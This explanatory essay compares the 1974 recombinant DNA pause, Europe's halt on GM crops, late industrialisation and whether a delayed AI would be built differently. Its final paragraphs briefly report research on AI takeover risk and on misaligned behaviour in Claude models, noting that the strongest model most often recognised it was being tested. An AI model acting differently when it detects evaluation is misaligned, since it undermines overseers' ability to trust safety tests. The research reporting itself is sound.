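Genetic engineering has been deliberately paused twice, unlike American reactor building, where the long gap grew out of many separate cancellations. In July 1974 a group of biologists asked their colleagues to put off certain experiments, and the work resumed seven months later. In June 1999 five European governments said they would block new genetically modified crops until the EU changed its rules. The EU had changed them by 2004, but European farmers still grow almost none of these crops.

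The European case is an example of institutional hysteresis, in which the rules, organisations and habits formed during a temporary measure outlast the original reason for it.

### The experiments that biologists put off

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining pieces of DNA from different organisms. By 1973, researchers in California could cut DNA so that its ends stuck to any other DNA cut the same way, then put the joined DNA into bacteria, which copied it.

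Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, already had doubts about such work. He had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. According to Fredrickson's *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (1991), another biologist telephoned Berg in June 1971 to object, and Berg postponed that part of the project. Two years later scientists at a conference asked the US National Academy of Sciences to study the risks, and the Academy put Berg in charge.

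His committee replied with a one-page letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only for caution with other animal DNA, which let much of the field carry on.

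Those who called for the pause admitted that they were judging potential risks and had few data. They said it should end once scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to stop the new molecules from spreading. An international meeting early the next year would review the matter.

Nobody could enforce the pause, but *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that every laboratory observed it. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama promised to stop experiments he had already begun. Compliance was probably easier because few laboratories had the technique and they expected to wait only months.

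### How the pause ended

In February 1975 about 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They had learned little about the hazards during the pause because, as Fredrickson points out, the experiments they had put off were the ones that could have shown whether the work was dangerous. Two British researchers did present evidence that K-12, the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli*, was unlikely to pass new genes to other gut bacteria, but the debate moved too fast for most people to take it in.

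The more useful result was a way to restart the research safely without knowing how large the hazards were. Sydney Brenner, a molecular biologist from Cambridge, England, promoted "biological containment", which meant building bacteria and viruses that could not survive outside a laboratory. One group designed a safer virus on paper overnight. The letter had set out two conditions for ending the pause, either of which would be enough, and this work partly met the one that did not require assessing the risks first.

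On the last morning Brenner called for a vote on the words "Work should proceed, but with appropriate safeguards; the pause is over." Nearly everyone agreed. Four or five people, including James Watson and Stanley Cohen, voted against the full conference statement. Watson and Cohen had both signed the original letter, but Watson wanted the work to resume without such detailed restrictions. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules.

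The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, by Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, divided experiments into four levels of risk and matched each to a level of containment. Precautions ranged from wearing lab coats and not eating at the bench at the lowest level to working behind air locks and showering on the way out at the highest. Protection was to be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved. A few experiments stayed off limits, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs.

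### Rules that loosened

The pause lasted about as long as the six-month AI pause proposed in 2023, but the strict rules lasted much longer. NIH issued full guidelines in 1976. Scientists at a 1977 meeting dismissed the fear that K-12 might turn into a dangerous gut germ, yet Fredrickson reports that the rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978. For some experiments, the delay was therefore closer to four years than seven months.

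During those years the scientists nearly lost control over how their research would be regulated. Opponents asked courts to forbid the research, and members of Congress drafted bills to regulate it. According to Distillations, a history of science magazine, an interviewer asked Berg in March 1977 whether he regretted speaking out. He said that it had been right at the time, but that he did not know what he would do if he had the choice again. Congress passed no restrictive law. If it had written the 1976 containment levels into a statute, NIH could not have relaxed them on its own.

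By 1995 scientists had done millions of these experiments with no documented harm to public health. Most were no longer regulated, and some had become school exercises. Berg and Singer, who report this, helped organise Asilomar and are not neutral about its success, but the safety record does not depend on their opinion of the meeting.

Useful products took longer than the scientists at Asilomar had expected, mainly because genes proved hard to manipulate. American regulators approved the first medicine, human insulin made by bacteria, in 1982. Even if the pause had delayed everything by its full seven months, it would account for only a small part of the eight years between Berg's letter and that approval.

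The guidelines may have affected who first made human insulin. In 1978 a Harvard team had to go to a high-security laboratory in England to try to copy the human insulin gene. Genentech, a new Californian company, and its partners instead built the gene from chemicals, which the guidelines treated more leniently, and they succeeded first. Patients would probably have received much the same drug either way.

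The science therefore seems to have gone where it would have gone anyway, after a short delay. The pause is more likely to have had a lasting effect on the safety rules. The NIH committee was still meeting in 1990, and American universities still have committees that review such experiments. Some regulation would surely have come without the pause, since lawyers at Asilomar told the scientists that government would insist on it. The pause may have had more effect on the form of that regulation, because the scientists' early agreement gave NIH guidelines it could adopt at once and revise later.

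Because the debate had centred on a new technique, regulators continued to treat its products as a special class, which Berg and Singer regret. They held engineered plants to stricter standards than conventionally bred ones, even when the breeders' genetic changes were less predictable. European law made a similar distinction.

### Europe stops approving crops

From 1990, EU law required approval before anyone could sell or plant a genetically modified organism. The first large shipments of modified American soybeans reached Europe in autumn 1996. A few months earlier, the British government had admitted, after years of saying beef was safe, that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from cattle with "mad cow disease". Environmental groups campaigned against the soybeans, supermarkets began removing modified ingredients from their own brands, and several governments banned crops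 that the EU had already approved.

In June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would hold up new approvals until the EU had rules for labelling genetically modified products and tracing them through the food supply. People call the halt "de facto" because no law imposed it.

The United States, Canada and Argentina took the matter to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. In 2006 a WTO panel found that the EU had unduly delayed its approvals and that several national bans lacked a proper risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether the crops were safe. By then the EU had brought in the labelling and tracing rules and, in May 2004, approved a modified sweetcorn for import.

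After that, the EU kept approving imports of modified crops, largely for animal feed. The only new crop it approved for cultivation was a starch potato, which the German company BASF introduced in 2010 and soon abandoned. In 2015 the EU let national governments ban cultivation for reasons other than safety, such as farm policy or land use. Seventeen countries and parts of two others did so. In 2019 farmers planted about 72 million hectares of modified crops in the United States, 53 million in Brazil and 0.1 million in the EU. Nearly all of the EU's crop was insect-resistant maize in Spain.

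### Why the halt outlasted its cause

Procedures were one reason. Under the new system governments voted on each crop, and they seldom reached the required majority either way, so applications could wait for years. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the GMO law of 2001 also covered plants made with tools such as CRISPR, which makes small, precise changes to DNA and did not exist until 2012.

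That law required applicants to supply a test that could identify their plant. Such a test is easy to make if the plant contains a gene from a bacterium, but a small edit may look exactly like a natural mutation. Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026), an article by two legal scholars, concludes that gene-edited plants could not in practice win approval.

As early as 1992, the European consumers' organisation suggested that once regulators had enough experience, they should adopt a quicker procedure for any type of product that proved not to need a long assessment. The EU took more than thirty years to adopt one for some plants, whereas NIH relaxed its guidelines within three. According to Verfassungsblog, the European Commission also never produced a required report on how the 2001 law was working.

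The rules also created groups with an interest in keeping them. Austrian food companies sell products under a "GMO-free" label, and their association, ARGE Gentechnik-frei, campaigns against deregulation. Its members need tracing rules to keep modified ingredients out and to support the label's claim. Companies on the other side left. BASF moved its plant science headquarters from Germany to North Carolina in 2012, and the seed company Monsanto withdrew most of its applications to grow new crops in Europe in 2013. A company that has left has less reason to lobby for change, much as laid-off workers have no say when those who kept their jobs negotiate wages.

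Public opinion is harder to interpret. In a 2010 EU survey, about six in ten people opposed encouraging genetically modified food. According to a Verfassungsblog article, few European consumers now fear it, which is unsurprising because shoppers almost never come across an approved GMO product. If so, the halt has calmed people without giving them any experience that might change their minds.

### The new rules of 2026

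The EU has now partly bypassed its old GMO rules. On 17 June 2026 it adopted a regulation on "new genomic techniques", which cover precise edits to a plant's own DNA and the insertion of genes from plants it could breed with. According to the European Commission, the new rules apply from 17 July 2028, and these plants remain under the GMO rules until then.

The regulation divides the plants into two categories. Category 1 plants have only changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and the law will treat them largely like ordinary plants. Category 2 plants have more extensive changes and will still need a risk assessment, approval and labels, and governments may still ban their cultivation (European Parliament, *Plants obtained by certain new genomic techniques and their food and feed*, 2026). Organic farmers may not use plants from either category.

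No plant can enter category 1 if its edits make it tolerate herbicides or produce a known insecticide, the two traits that made modified crops so popular with farmers in the Americas. The crops that Europe stopped approving in the 1990s therefore face the same barriers as before. *Review 606*, from the anti-GM campaign website GMWatch, notes that the industry has not managed to roll back the restrictions on older GMOs. The EU also has no similar route for edited farm animals or microorganisms, according to *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* (Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti, 2024).

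Microwave transmission undermined the old regulation of American telephones in a similar way. A new technology gave legislators a reason to make an exception, which was easier than persuading defenders of the old rules to give them up.

The exception is still in dispute. When the Council of the European Union, which represents the member governments, adopted its position in spring 2026, Austria, Croatia, Hungary, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia voted against, and Belgium, Bulgaria and Germany abstained. In September, Slovakia and a group of German organic plant breeders each sued in the EU's courts, as GMWatch's *Slovakia and German plant breeders sue the EU over new GMO rules* reports. ARGE Gentechnik-frei's *Slowakei klagt gegen EU-NGT-Verordnung* (2026) calls on Austria to support Slovakia.

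The Slovak case relies on the 2018 ruling that all such plants are GMOs, according to SAFE (2026), a food safety group that supports the case. The ruling seems to be weak support by itself, because the court was interpreting a law that the legislature has since changed. TASR's *PM Fico* reports that Slovak opponents also argue that the regulation breaches the EU's precautionary principle. That argument may be stronger, because the principle is in the EU's treaties and ordinary legislation cannot override it.

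### What made one pause easier to end

| | Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | Modified crops in the EU, from 1999 |
|---|---|---|
| Who could end it | The scientists who had begun it, with their funders | Governments that answered to voters, and the Commission |
| Stated condition for ending it | Better knowledge of the hazards, or adequate containment | Rules for labelling and tracing |
| Who stood to gain from restarting | The same scientists | Mainly seed companies and farmers |
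| Who else had stopped | Every laboratory with the technique | Almost none of the main farming exporters |

Both pauses had a stated end condition, so a condition alone is not enough to ensure that a pause ends. Berg's committee chose one that matched its worry, because most of the reason for waiting was gone if a bacterium could not live outside the laboratory. Labels met the five governments' demand, but they did not address the objections of voters who did not want the crops in their country at all.

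The pause was easy to lift partly because the scientists at Asilomar badly wanted to get back to work and could change the rules without winning an election. Leaving the decision to them would have been a weakness if the organisms had been dangerous, because their careers depended on how they judged the risk. Science for the People, an activist group, argued in an open letter to the conference that scientists should not decide alone, and asked for the pause to continue until the public had a say. The conference did not formally discuss the letter.

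The benefits of genetic engineering were easier to see in medicine than in food. Someone with diabetes could see the use of bacteria that made human insulin, and Europeans accepted the insulin even while they rejected modified food. The early crops mostly saved farmers work or pesticide, and shoppers noticed little difference in price or quality.

Because the 1974 pause was worldwide, no laboratory could gain by working somewhere it didn't apply. In the second pause, Europe stopped while the Americas continued, and companies moved their investment to the Americas, as the airlines had moved to Frankfurt while Berlin was cut off. By 2026 several gene-edited products were on sale or nearly ready outside the EU, according to a European Parliament statement reproduced in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*.

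### An accident, or what Europeans wanted?

On one reading, Europe's halt was an unfortunate accident of timing. The soybeans arrived just as mad cow disease had destroyed trust in food regulators, and rules made in response to temporary fears became permanent. If the soybeans had arrived five years earlier, Europeans might have grown used to them before the scare. According to Verfassungsblog, decades of risk assessment have since found no new hazards from genetic modification, yet the rules stayed. Some European farmers clearly wanted the crops. Romanians planted more than 100,000 hectares of modified soybeans in 2006 and had to stop when their country joined the EU the next year.

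The other reading is that Europeans got roughly what they wanted. The coalition behind the German lawsuit says almost no modified crops grow in Europe because consumers and the market opposed them, according to GMWatch's *Lawsuit filed with European Court of Justice against new genetic engineering regulation*. Seventeen governments chose to ban cultivation in 2015, long after the food scares and nine years after the trade ruling. Many objections also had little to do with safety, so safety evidence would not have answered them. In 2024 researchers at the University of Bayreuth convened a citizens' jury on gene-edited plants. Its members argued most about labelling and wanted no patents on the plants. They recommended listing edited ingredients separately from GMOs, which is a demand for choice rather than a ban.

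The small area planted is weak evidence for this second reading. European farmers can plant only one modified crop, a maize that resists a pest many northern farmers rarely see, so they might plant little of it even if everyone approved. Europeans also buy meat and milk from animals fed imported modified soybeans, and these products need no label. Opinion polls have a different weakness, because people formed their views after the halt had removed the products from the market.

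Timing probably explains why the halt began when it did and why it was so severe. It explains less well why elected governments of many parties renewed the restrictions sixteen years later, and some lasting public preference seems to have contributed too. But that preference might have been weaker if Europeans had spent those sixteen years eating genetically engineered food.

The new rules will not be a clean test of whether shoppers accept edited food, because Category 1 seeds must carry a label but food made from the plants need not. If edited wheat sells well after 2028, that may show only that shoppers could not tell which loaves contained it.

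## Countries that industrialised late: the same transition by another road

European farmers who plant gene-edited crops after 2028 will be able to copy growers in countries that started earlier. Countries that industrialised late could likewise copy those that had gone before them. Britain industrialised first, Germany and Russia followed decades later, and South Korea later still. Their histories are the closest thing we have to a trial in which the same transition starts at different dates.

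### What a late start changes

In *Economic Backwardness in Historical Perspective* (1962), the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron argued that a backward country may develop quite differently from an advanced one because of its backwardness. Karl Marx had written that an industrial country shows a less developed country what its future will look like. Gerschenkron called this a half-truth, though he agreed that nineteenth-century Germany had followed England's road.

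The longer a country had waited to industrialise, the more inventions it could borrow. It could buy the newest machines, and there were few owners of older ones to resist them. But it lacked things Britain had built up slowly, such as savings, skilled workers and people willing to risk money on factories, and other institutions had to make up for their absence.

Gerschenkron eventually put the argument as six propositions, which the economist Justin Yifu Lin (2018), in *The Latecomer Advantages and Disadvantages*, sets out in full. The more backward a country was when it began:

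- the more sudden and rapid was its first burst of manufacturing growth, which he called the "great spurt";
- the larger were its plants and firms;
- the more it concentrated on producers' goods, such as machinery and steel, rather than goods for households;
- the harder it held down its people's consumption;
- the more it relied on special institutions to raise capital and direct industry, and the more coercive these were;
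- the less its farmers helped by becoming more productive and buying industrial goods.

English manufacturers could pay for their early factories largely with their own firms' money. Germany had less capital and needed it faster, so large banks supplied it and helped guide the firms that borrowed. In Russia, capital was so scarce and distrust of industry so common that Gerschenkron thought only the state could start rapid industrial growth.

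The growth figures mostly fit. According to tables in the Modern History Sourcebook, British industrial output roughly doubled between 1865–74 and 1905–13, while Germany's quadrupled and Russia's rose more than sevenfold. Italy also started late, but its output only slightly more than doubled.

South Korea's rise after the Second World War was faster still. According to Lin's figures, its income per person rose from 9 percent of the American level in 1950 to 63 percent in 2008. Japan went from 20 to 72 percent in thirty years, but it is a less clear example because it had industrialised before the war and was partly recovering from defeat. Scholars also disagree about how far the state led Japan's original industrialisation.

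### How the thesis fared when tested

Barsby (1969), in *Economic Backwardness and the Characteristics of Development*, made what he believed was the first statistical test. He left out England because it had no earlier industrialiser to follow, and he lacked the data to test the claims about plant size and consumption. He found that the later starters already devoted a larger share of their manufacturing to producers' goods before their spurts began. They seem to have absorbed foreign technology gradually over many years, so their spurts look less sudden.

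The claim about banks has a more mixed record. If Gerschenkron was right, banks should have mattered most in moderately backward countries such as Germany, and less both in England, which didn't need them, and in Russia, where they were not enough. Good (1973), in *Backwardness and the Role of Banking in Nineteenth-Century European Industrialization*, checked this by comparing bank assets with gross national product (GNP), a measure of a country's total output:

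| Country | Start of spurt | Yearly growth in the ratio of bank assets to GNP | Ratio at the start | Ratio twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 1783 | 2.4% | 18% | 30% |
| France | 1829 | 2.0% | 6% | 9% |
| Belgium | 1833 | 4.8% | 6% | 16% |
| Germany | 1850 | 6.3% | 5% | 16% |
| Denmark | 1870 | 1.1% | 30% | 37% |
| Sweden | 1880 | 2.0% | 49% | 74% |
| Russia | 1884 | 1.3% | 18% | 23% |
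| Italy | 1896 | 2.5% | 22% | 35% |

Banking grew fastest in Germany and Belgium, as the thesis predicts, but France does not fit. The size of the banking sectors contradicts the thesis, because they were smallest in the moderately backward countries, both before and after their spurts. Good suggests that German banks may simply have been catching up with the demands of industry. He adds that the banks' advice could have mattered more than their size, but his figures can't show whether it did.

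*Patterns of European Industrialization*, a collection of essays that Richard Sylla and Gianni Toniolo published in 1991, tested Gerschenkron's thesis country by country. According to Kiesling's (1996) review, the essay on Britain supported the thesis, finding that British growth had been longer and slower than anything on the continent. The essay on Italy found that German banks may not have done much there, and that the country was probably richer in 1900 than Gerschenkron had supposed. The essay on Austria-Hungary did not confirm the thesis. Olga Crisp argued that newer research on Russia, Gerschenkron's central case, was highly inconsistent with it, and emphasised the railways instead. Kiesling replies that the Russian government had supplied the capital for those railways, much as Gerschenkron would have expected.

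Richard Tilly, writing on Germany, complained that Gerschenkron's thesis does not explain why states act as they do. This gap is serious because being behind gives a government a reason to industrialise but does not ensure that it will do so, or do it well. Fishlow (2003), in *Alexander Gerschenkron*, similarly notes that Gerschenkron gave too little attention to the groups competing to control the state and to the many countries where development failed.

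Those failures became easier to see after 1945. Most developing countries tried state-led industrialisation, using measures that Lin compares to those of the most backward European countries in Gerschenkron's account. He reports that the developing countries typically grew fast for a while and then stagnated, with frequent crises. Bénétrix, O'Rourke and Williamson give a more favourable picture of the period, finding that less industrialised countries did most of their catching up in manufacturing between 1950 and 1973, when such policies were widespread. The two findings are compatible if a government can start a spurt of growth more easily than it can sustain one.

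The thesis describes fairly well how late starters differed from Britain, but it is much less reliable for predicting which institutions a late starter will use or whether those institutions will work.

### Do latecomers end up as rich?

Economists often measure catching up as the share of an income gap that closes each year. The classic estimate is about 2 percent. At that rate, half the gap closes in 35 years, according to the World Bank study *Global Productivity*. The gap is proportional, so a country with a quarter of the leader's income would have half of it after 35 years and about 70 percent of it after 70 years.

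The 2 percent figure depends on allowing for differences in countries' long-run characteristics. Barro (2012), in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, made this allowance and estimated a rate of 1.7 percent a year across 80 countries since the 1960s. (For 34 countries with records from the late nineteenth century, he got 2.4 percent.) Each country is therefore catching up with an income level that depends on its own circumstances and may be far below that of the richest countries. Where circumstances are similar, the gaps tend to close. Barro and Sala-i-Martin, in *Convergence*, found clear evidence of this among the American states.

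Worldwide, poor countries mostly fell further behind. The ratio between the incomes of the richest and poorest countries grew about fivefold from 1870 to 1990. Kremer, Willis and You (2021) found in *Converging to Convergence* that the pattern then reversed. The gap widened by 0.5 percent a year from 1985 to 1995, but narrowed by 0.7 percent a year from 2005 to 2015. At that rate, halving the gap would take about a century.

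In *Comment*, Acemoglu and Molina (2022) argued that the statistical method had produced the reversal. When they allowed every country its own permanent characteristics, they found that about 88 percent of countries had been converging and that the pattern had changed little. Kremer and colleagues answered that Acemoglu and Molina's method sets aside the differences between countries, which they wanted to study. Kremer and colleagues also found that the countries' separate long-run levels had moved closer together since 1990.

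The two sides are partly answering different questions. A country may be steadily approaching its own long-run income even if that income stays at a fifth of America's. Kremer and colleagues' measure is more relevant to whether latecomers reach the same destination, because it compares incomes between countries.

However, Johnson and Papageorgiou (2020), in *What Remains of Cross-Country Convergence?*, looked at the past fifty years as a whole and concluded that developing countries, as a group, had not closed the gap with rich ones. Kremer and colleagues also found that growth slowed in the richest quarter of countries while it sped up in the rest, and Imam (2026), in *Convergence from Above*, estimates that close to a third of measured convergence between 1960 and 2019 reflected rich countries falling back. *Growing Pains?*, a reply to Kremer and colleagues, adds that inequality within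 countries rose at the same time, so the poor gained less than the national averages suggest.

The trend may already have stopped. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects* (2026) reports that developing economies other than China and India are on course for nearly a decade without progress towards rich-country incomes.

Countries that start late can still reach a high income. Hong Kong and Singapore both had 23 percent of the American income level in 1950, and by 2008 they had 102 and 90 percent. But by Lin's count more than 80 percent of countries still have half of America's income or less, and some have lost ground, including Argentina, which fell from 52 percent of the American level to 35 percent between 1950 and 2008.

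### Who led, and for how long

Power followed a different pattern from income. Macmillan's *The Industrial Revolution and the Global Divide* gives each country's percentage share of world manufacturing output:

| | 1750 | 1800 | 1860 | 1880 | 1900 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 1.9 | 4.3 | 19.9 | 22.9 | 18.5 |
| Germany | 2.9 | 3.5 | 4.9 | 8.5 | 13.2 |
| United States | 0.1 | 0.8 | 7.2 | 14.7 | 23.6 |
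| Russia | 5.0 | 5.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | 8.8 |
| Japan | 3.8 | 3.5 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| China | 32.8 | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.5 | 6.2 |
| South Asia | 24.5 | 19.7 | 8.6 | 2.8 | 1.7 |

China and South Asia made more than half of the world's manufactured goods in 1750 but less than 8 percent by 1900. Estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch, which Macmillan also reproduces, show that manufacturing per person fell by more than half in China and by about 70 percent in India between 1750 and 1913, while in Britain it rose more than elevenfold.

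Britain became the world's leading manufacturer, despite its small size, because it industrialised first. Once several countries had the same technology, size mattered more than a head start. The United States had overtaken Britain by 1900, and Germany had by 1913. Germany then had 17.7 percent of world industrial production and Britain had 14.0, according to the Modern History Sourcebook's separate set of figures. Germany still produced less per person than Britain, so it drew ahead because it had more people.

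The gap between the early group and everyone else lasted much longer. In 1900 Europe and the United States together produced almost 86 percent of the world's manufactures. Germany began to industrialise rapidly almost seventy years after England and still became a great industrial power. China had no comparable period of growth in the nineteenth century, and it lost most of its share of the world economy for over a hundred years. The delay did Germany little lasting harm, partly because it already belonged to the group that was pulling ahead.

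A temporary lead can have lasting results if the leader uses it to change borders or governments. Britain ruled India throughout the decades when Britain's share of world manufacturing was highest. The countries that were ahead at the time drew many of today's borders, which stayed in place after those countries declined.

### A latecomer has someone to copy

Gerschenkron's late starters could borrow technology because other countries had industrialised first. A German manufacturer could buy an English machine that already worked, hire someone who had run one, and learn what had gone wrong with earlier models. If every country delayed AI together, none would have a finished example to study. They would all be in the position of England, which Barsby left out of his test because it had no earlier industrialiser to learn from.

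Development might still speed up after a worldwide pause in training, because better chips and new ideas would have accumulated in the meantime. But nobody would have tried those ideas at full scale, whereas Germany adopted machines that had long been in use. AI developers would therefore get little of the safety that Germany gained by starting late.

A delay by only some countries is closer to the historical case. If the United States, which is ahead of China, paused while China continued, American companies could later learn from Chinese systems, and the country might catch up in income as Germany did. It is less clear that the United States would regain its influence, because that would depend on what China had done in the meantime.

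Countries that are far behind may struggle to adopt AI. They can easily query a foreign model, but running their own systems takes computing power and expertise. Axios' *Poorest countries aren't set up to benefit from AI productivity* (2026) reports a World Bank estimate that the 24 poorest economies have less than 0.1 percent of the world's data-centre capacity. The bank's economists warn that many developing countries also lack the necessary local-language data. This resembles the post-war period, when technology was available to every country but only a few used it to catch up.

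### Who is in charge when it happens

Even if a delay is worldwide, Gerschenkron's argument about the people and institutions that manage a transition still applies. Factory owners who financed themselves led most of England's industrialisation, and the tsar's ministers led most of Russia's. Gerschenkron also thought that people in a backward country needed a stronger faith than the hope of profit to break with the past. He found it in Saint-Simon's socialism among French bankers, in nationalism in Germany and in Marxism in Russia. *Gerschenkron's Theory of Economics Backwardness*, a set of university lecture notes, summarises this as the claim that latecomers have more virulent ideologies of growth.

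His theory does not imply that AI would be more state-run if it came later. Britain's first mills were cheap enough for their owners to finance, but the companies now at the frontier of AI already spend enormous sums, so AI has had no equivalent of the small English factory. More generally, the institutions that carry out a transition are those that can raise the money and take charge at the time. In a different decade, those might be different companies answering to different governments, with different beliefs about what AI is for.

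In industry, these differences did not have to be permanent. Gerschenkron expected the special institutions to become less important as a country caught up. Banks would take over from the state in Russia, just as factories' own funds would later replace bank money in Germany. After the revolution of 1917, however, Russia's new government put the whole economy under central control. Kremer and colleagues found that policies and institutions around the world became more alike between 1985 and 2015 in most of the respects they could measure.

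But that kind of convergence took generations, during which governments fell and voters and rulers changed their minds. If advanced AI lets whoever manages the transition stay in power, which is the concern in the Forethought essay, their methods may never give way to others.

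## Graphics chips and language models: would a later AI be built the same way?

Late industrialisers often had different institutions from Britain's but used much the same machines, because they could buy or copy British ones. If AI arrived ten years late, the technology might differ as well as the institutions. Today's leading systems are large language models, neural networks that learn by predicting enormous amounts of human text, and most of them run on chips descended from video game graphics chips. If that combination came about by luck, a delay might allow another design to succeed, or it might entrench the present one further.

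### Chips made for video games

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called weights. Training means giving it examples and adjusting the weights until its answers improve. Researchers had most of the necessary ideas by the end of the 1980s, including backpropagation, the method for working out which way to adjust each weight, but their computers were poorly suited to training. An ordinary computer's main processor, the CPU, carries out varied instructions mostly one after another. Training consists largely of multiplying big grids of numbers, and most of those multiplications can happen at the same time.

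Graphics processing units (GPUs) are good at doing many calculations at once because games have to calculate the colours of many pixels at the same time. In the 2000s researchers began using them for other work, and in 2012 a network trained on two GPUs won a well-known image-recognition contest by a wide margin. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) compares two projects from that time. A Google team used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that learned to recognise cats, and a year later other researchers managed the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs.

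Hooker uses the phrase "hardware lottery" for cases where a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better than the alternatives. A good idea that doesn't suit the available tools can look like a failure, as neural networks did for more than twenty years, while systems of hand-written logical rules ran well on the computers of the day.

The capsule network is one of her more recent examples. Researchers designed it to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together, but its calculations ran badly on GPUs and similar chips, so large versions were hard to test. Like the gas-cooled reactor, it was never developed as much as its main competitor, so it is hard to know whether it would have been better, or to show that the lottery favored the worse design.

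Gamers paid for the early development of the graphics chips later used for neural networks, roughly as the US Navy paid for the early development of light-water reactors before another market took them over. Luck probably mattered less for the chips, because by the mid-2000s chip makers were struggling to make single processors faster and had begun to put several side by side. Without video games, suitable chips would probably still have been developed, but later.

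### What keeps the present design in place

Once neural networks worked on GPUs, companies bought more GPUs, and chip makers redesigned them to multiply grids of numbers faster. Programmers wrote software for those chips, students learned to use it, and investors could fund bigger versions of networks that had already worked. Each of these made the next network of the same kind cheaper to build. This resembles Arthur's increasing returns, except that several industries reinforce one another.

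An article from SIGARCH, an association of computer architects, calls an idea that does not suit current chips a high-risk long shot at best. In 2020, Hooker estimated that developing a new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years. Investors are unlikely to pay for a new chip until the idea has worked at a large scale, but the idea may never work at that scale without the chip.

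Far more money is now at stake, since developers train single models on hundreds of thousands of GPUs. The engineering effort has grown too. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that as chips get faster and more of them work together, engineers have to work hard just to keep them busy. A company that uses the same share of its chips' theoretical speed every year might appear to have made no progress, even though its engineers solved new problems each year. Much of that work would not help with a very different design.

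### Were language models bound to win?

One argument that a later AI would be built the same way is that the transformer's advantage grows with computing power. Before 2017, a common network for handling text was the LSTM, which reads a passage one word at a time. The transformer, on which nearly all current language models are based, compares all the words of a passage with one another at once. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* describes experiments on how much computing each needs for the same result. The transformer was about 6 times as efficient as the LSTM in training runs of 10¹⁵ operations and about 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. The researchers extrapolated an advantage of about 91 times at the scale at which the transformer first appeared. As chips became cheaper, somebody was likely to notice an advantage that grew like this.

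This is good evidence that the LSTM was going to lose, but it says little about designs that nobody has trained at scale.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, give another reason to think the design details were not decisive. They trained small models using different combinations of the published methods and text collections from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. The gains from data hardly depended on which model they used. If much of the ability comes from the text, a developer who started in 2035 could draw on the same text and might end up with something similar. But all the models in the study were transformers, and Patel and Han warn that data may matter less for large models. They think the main contribution of model research was to make larger training runs possible.

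On the opposite view, language models were one path among several, and the field committed to them only after OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3 drew attention to how much a bigger model could do. In the 2010s, some of the most admired AI systems learned by playing games. Researchers also worked with explicit rules or split problems among small specialised networks. People who hold this view can accept that making language models bigger works very well, but they think making something else bigger might have worked too.

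By 2019 the text needed to train a large language model was on the web and the chips were on sale, so in most versions of history one would probably have appeared within a few years. It is less certain that a language model would have come before a comparably capable system of another kind. The order could have mattered, because the first design to attract large investment influences which chips get built.

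No rival seems to have displaced the standard design. The research group Epoch AI combines many ability tests into an index, and it labels every model that set a record from June 2025 to June 2026 a reasoning model. These are language models further trained to work through a problem in writing before they answer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the index in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*.

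The best-known alternatives include state-space models, which keep a running summary of a text instead of looking back over all of it, and diffusion models, which refine a whole passage at once rather than writing it word by word. Companies publish few details of their best systems, so some may already use these ideas. The index is also weaker evidence than it looks that the alternatives are worse, because they have had less money and less suitable chips. If Hooker is right, they would perform worse for that reason alone.

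The standard way of building a language model has meanwhile changed. Pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, is now followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Mowshowitz (2026) observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that nearly all the company's progress in that time came from training after the pretraining stage. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149 on a combined measure of capability. A model from 2026 may therefore have learned much more of its behaviour by trial and error than one from 2023, though both are language models.

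### Would a different design be safer?

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) suggests that the current approach to AI might be unusually safe. A system that learns from human writing gains a deep understanding of human values, so training it to act on them is relatively easy. It would seem much harder to teach those values to a system that had learned from scratch to win strategy games such as StarCraft. The longer superintelligence takes to arrive, the more likely it is to come from a later approach that lacks this advantage. Forethought still expects a later transition to carry a lower risk of AI takeover, mainly because more safety research would have been done and the transition would be slower, but it calls this the most convincing argument against that view.

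Some evidence for it comes from Anthropic. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by the company's chief science officer, Kaplan, presents data on its models. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the article, Kaplan compared four Claude models that had gone through the same later training. Those with stronger pretraining behaved better in automated tests, and the score for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for the weakest to 2.67 for the strongest. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because the strongest model was also the most likely to recognise that it was being tested. The comparison also covers only four models from one company, so it can't settle the matter.

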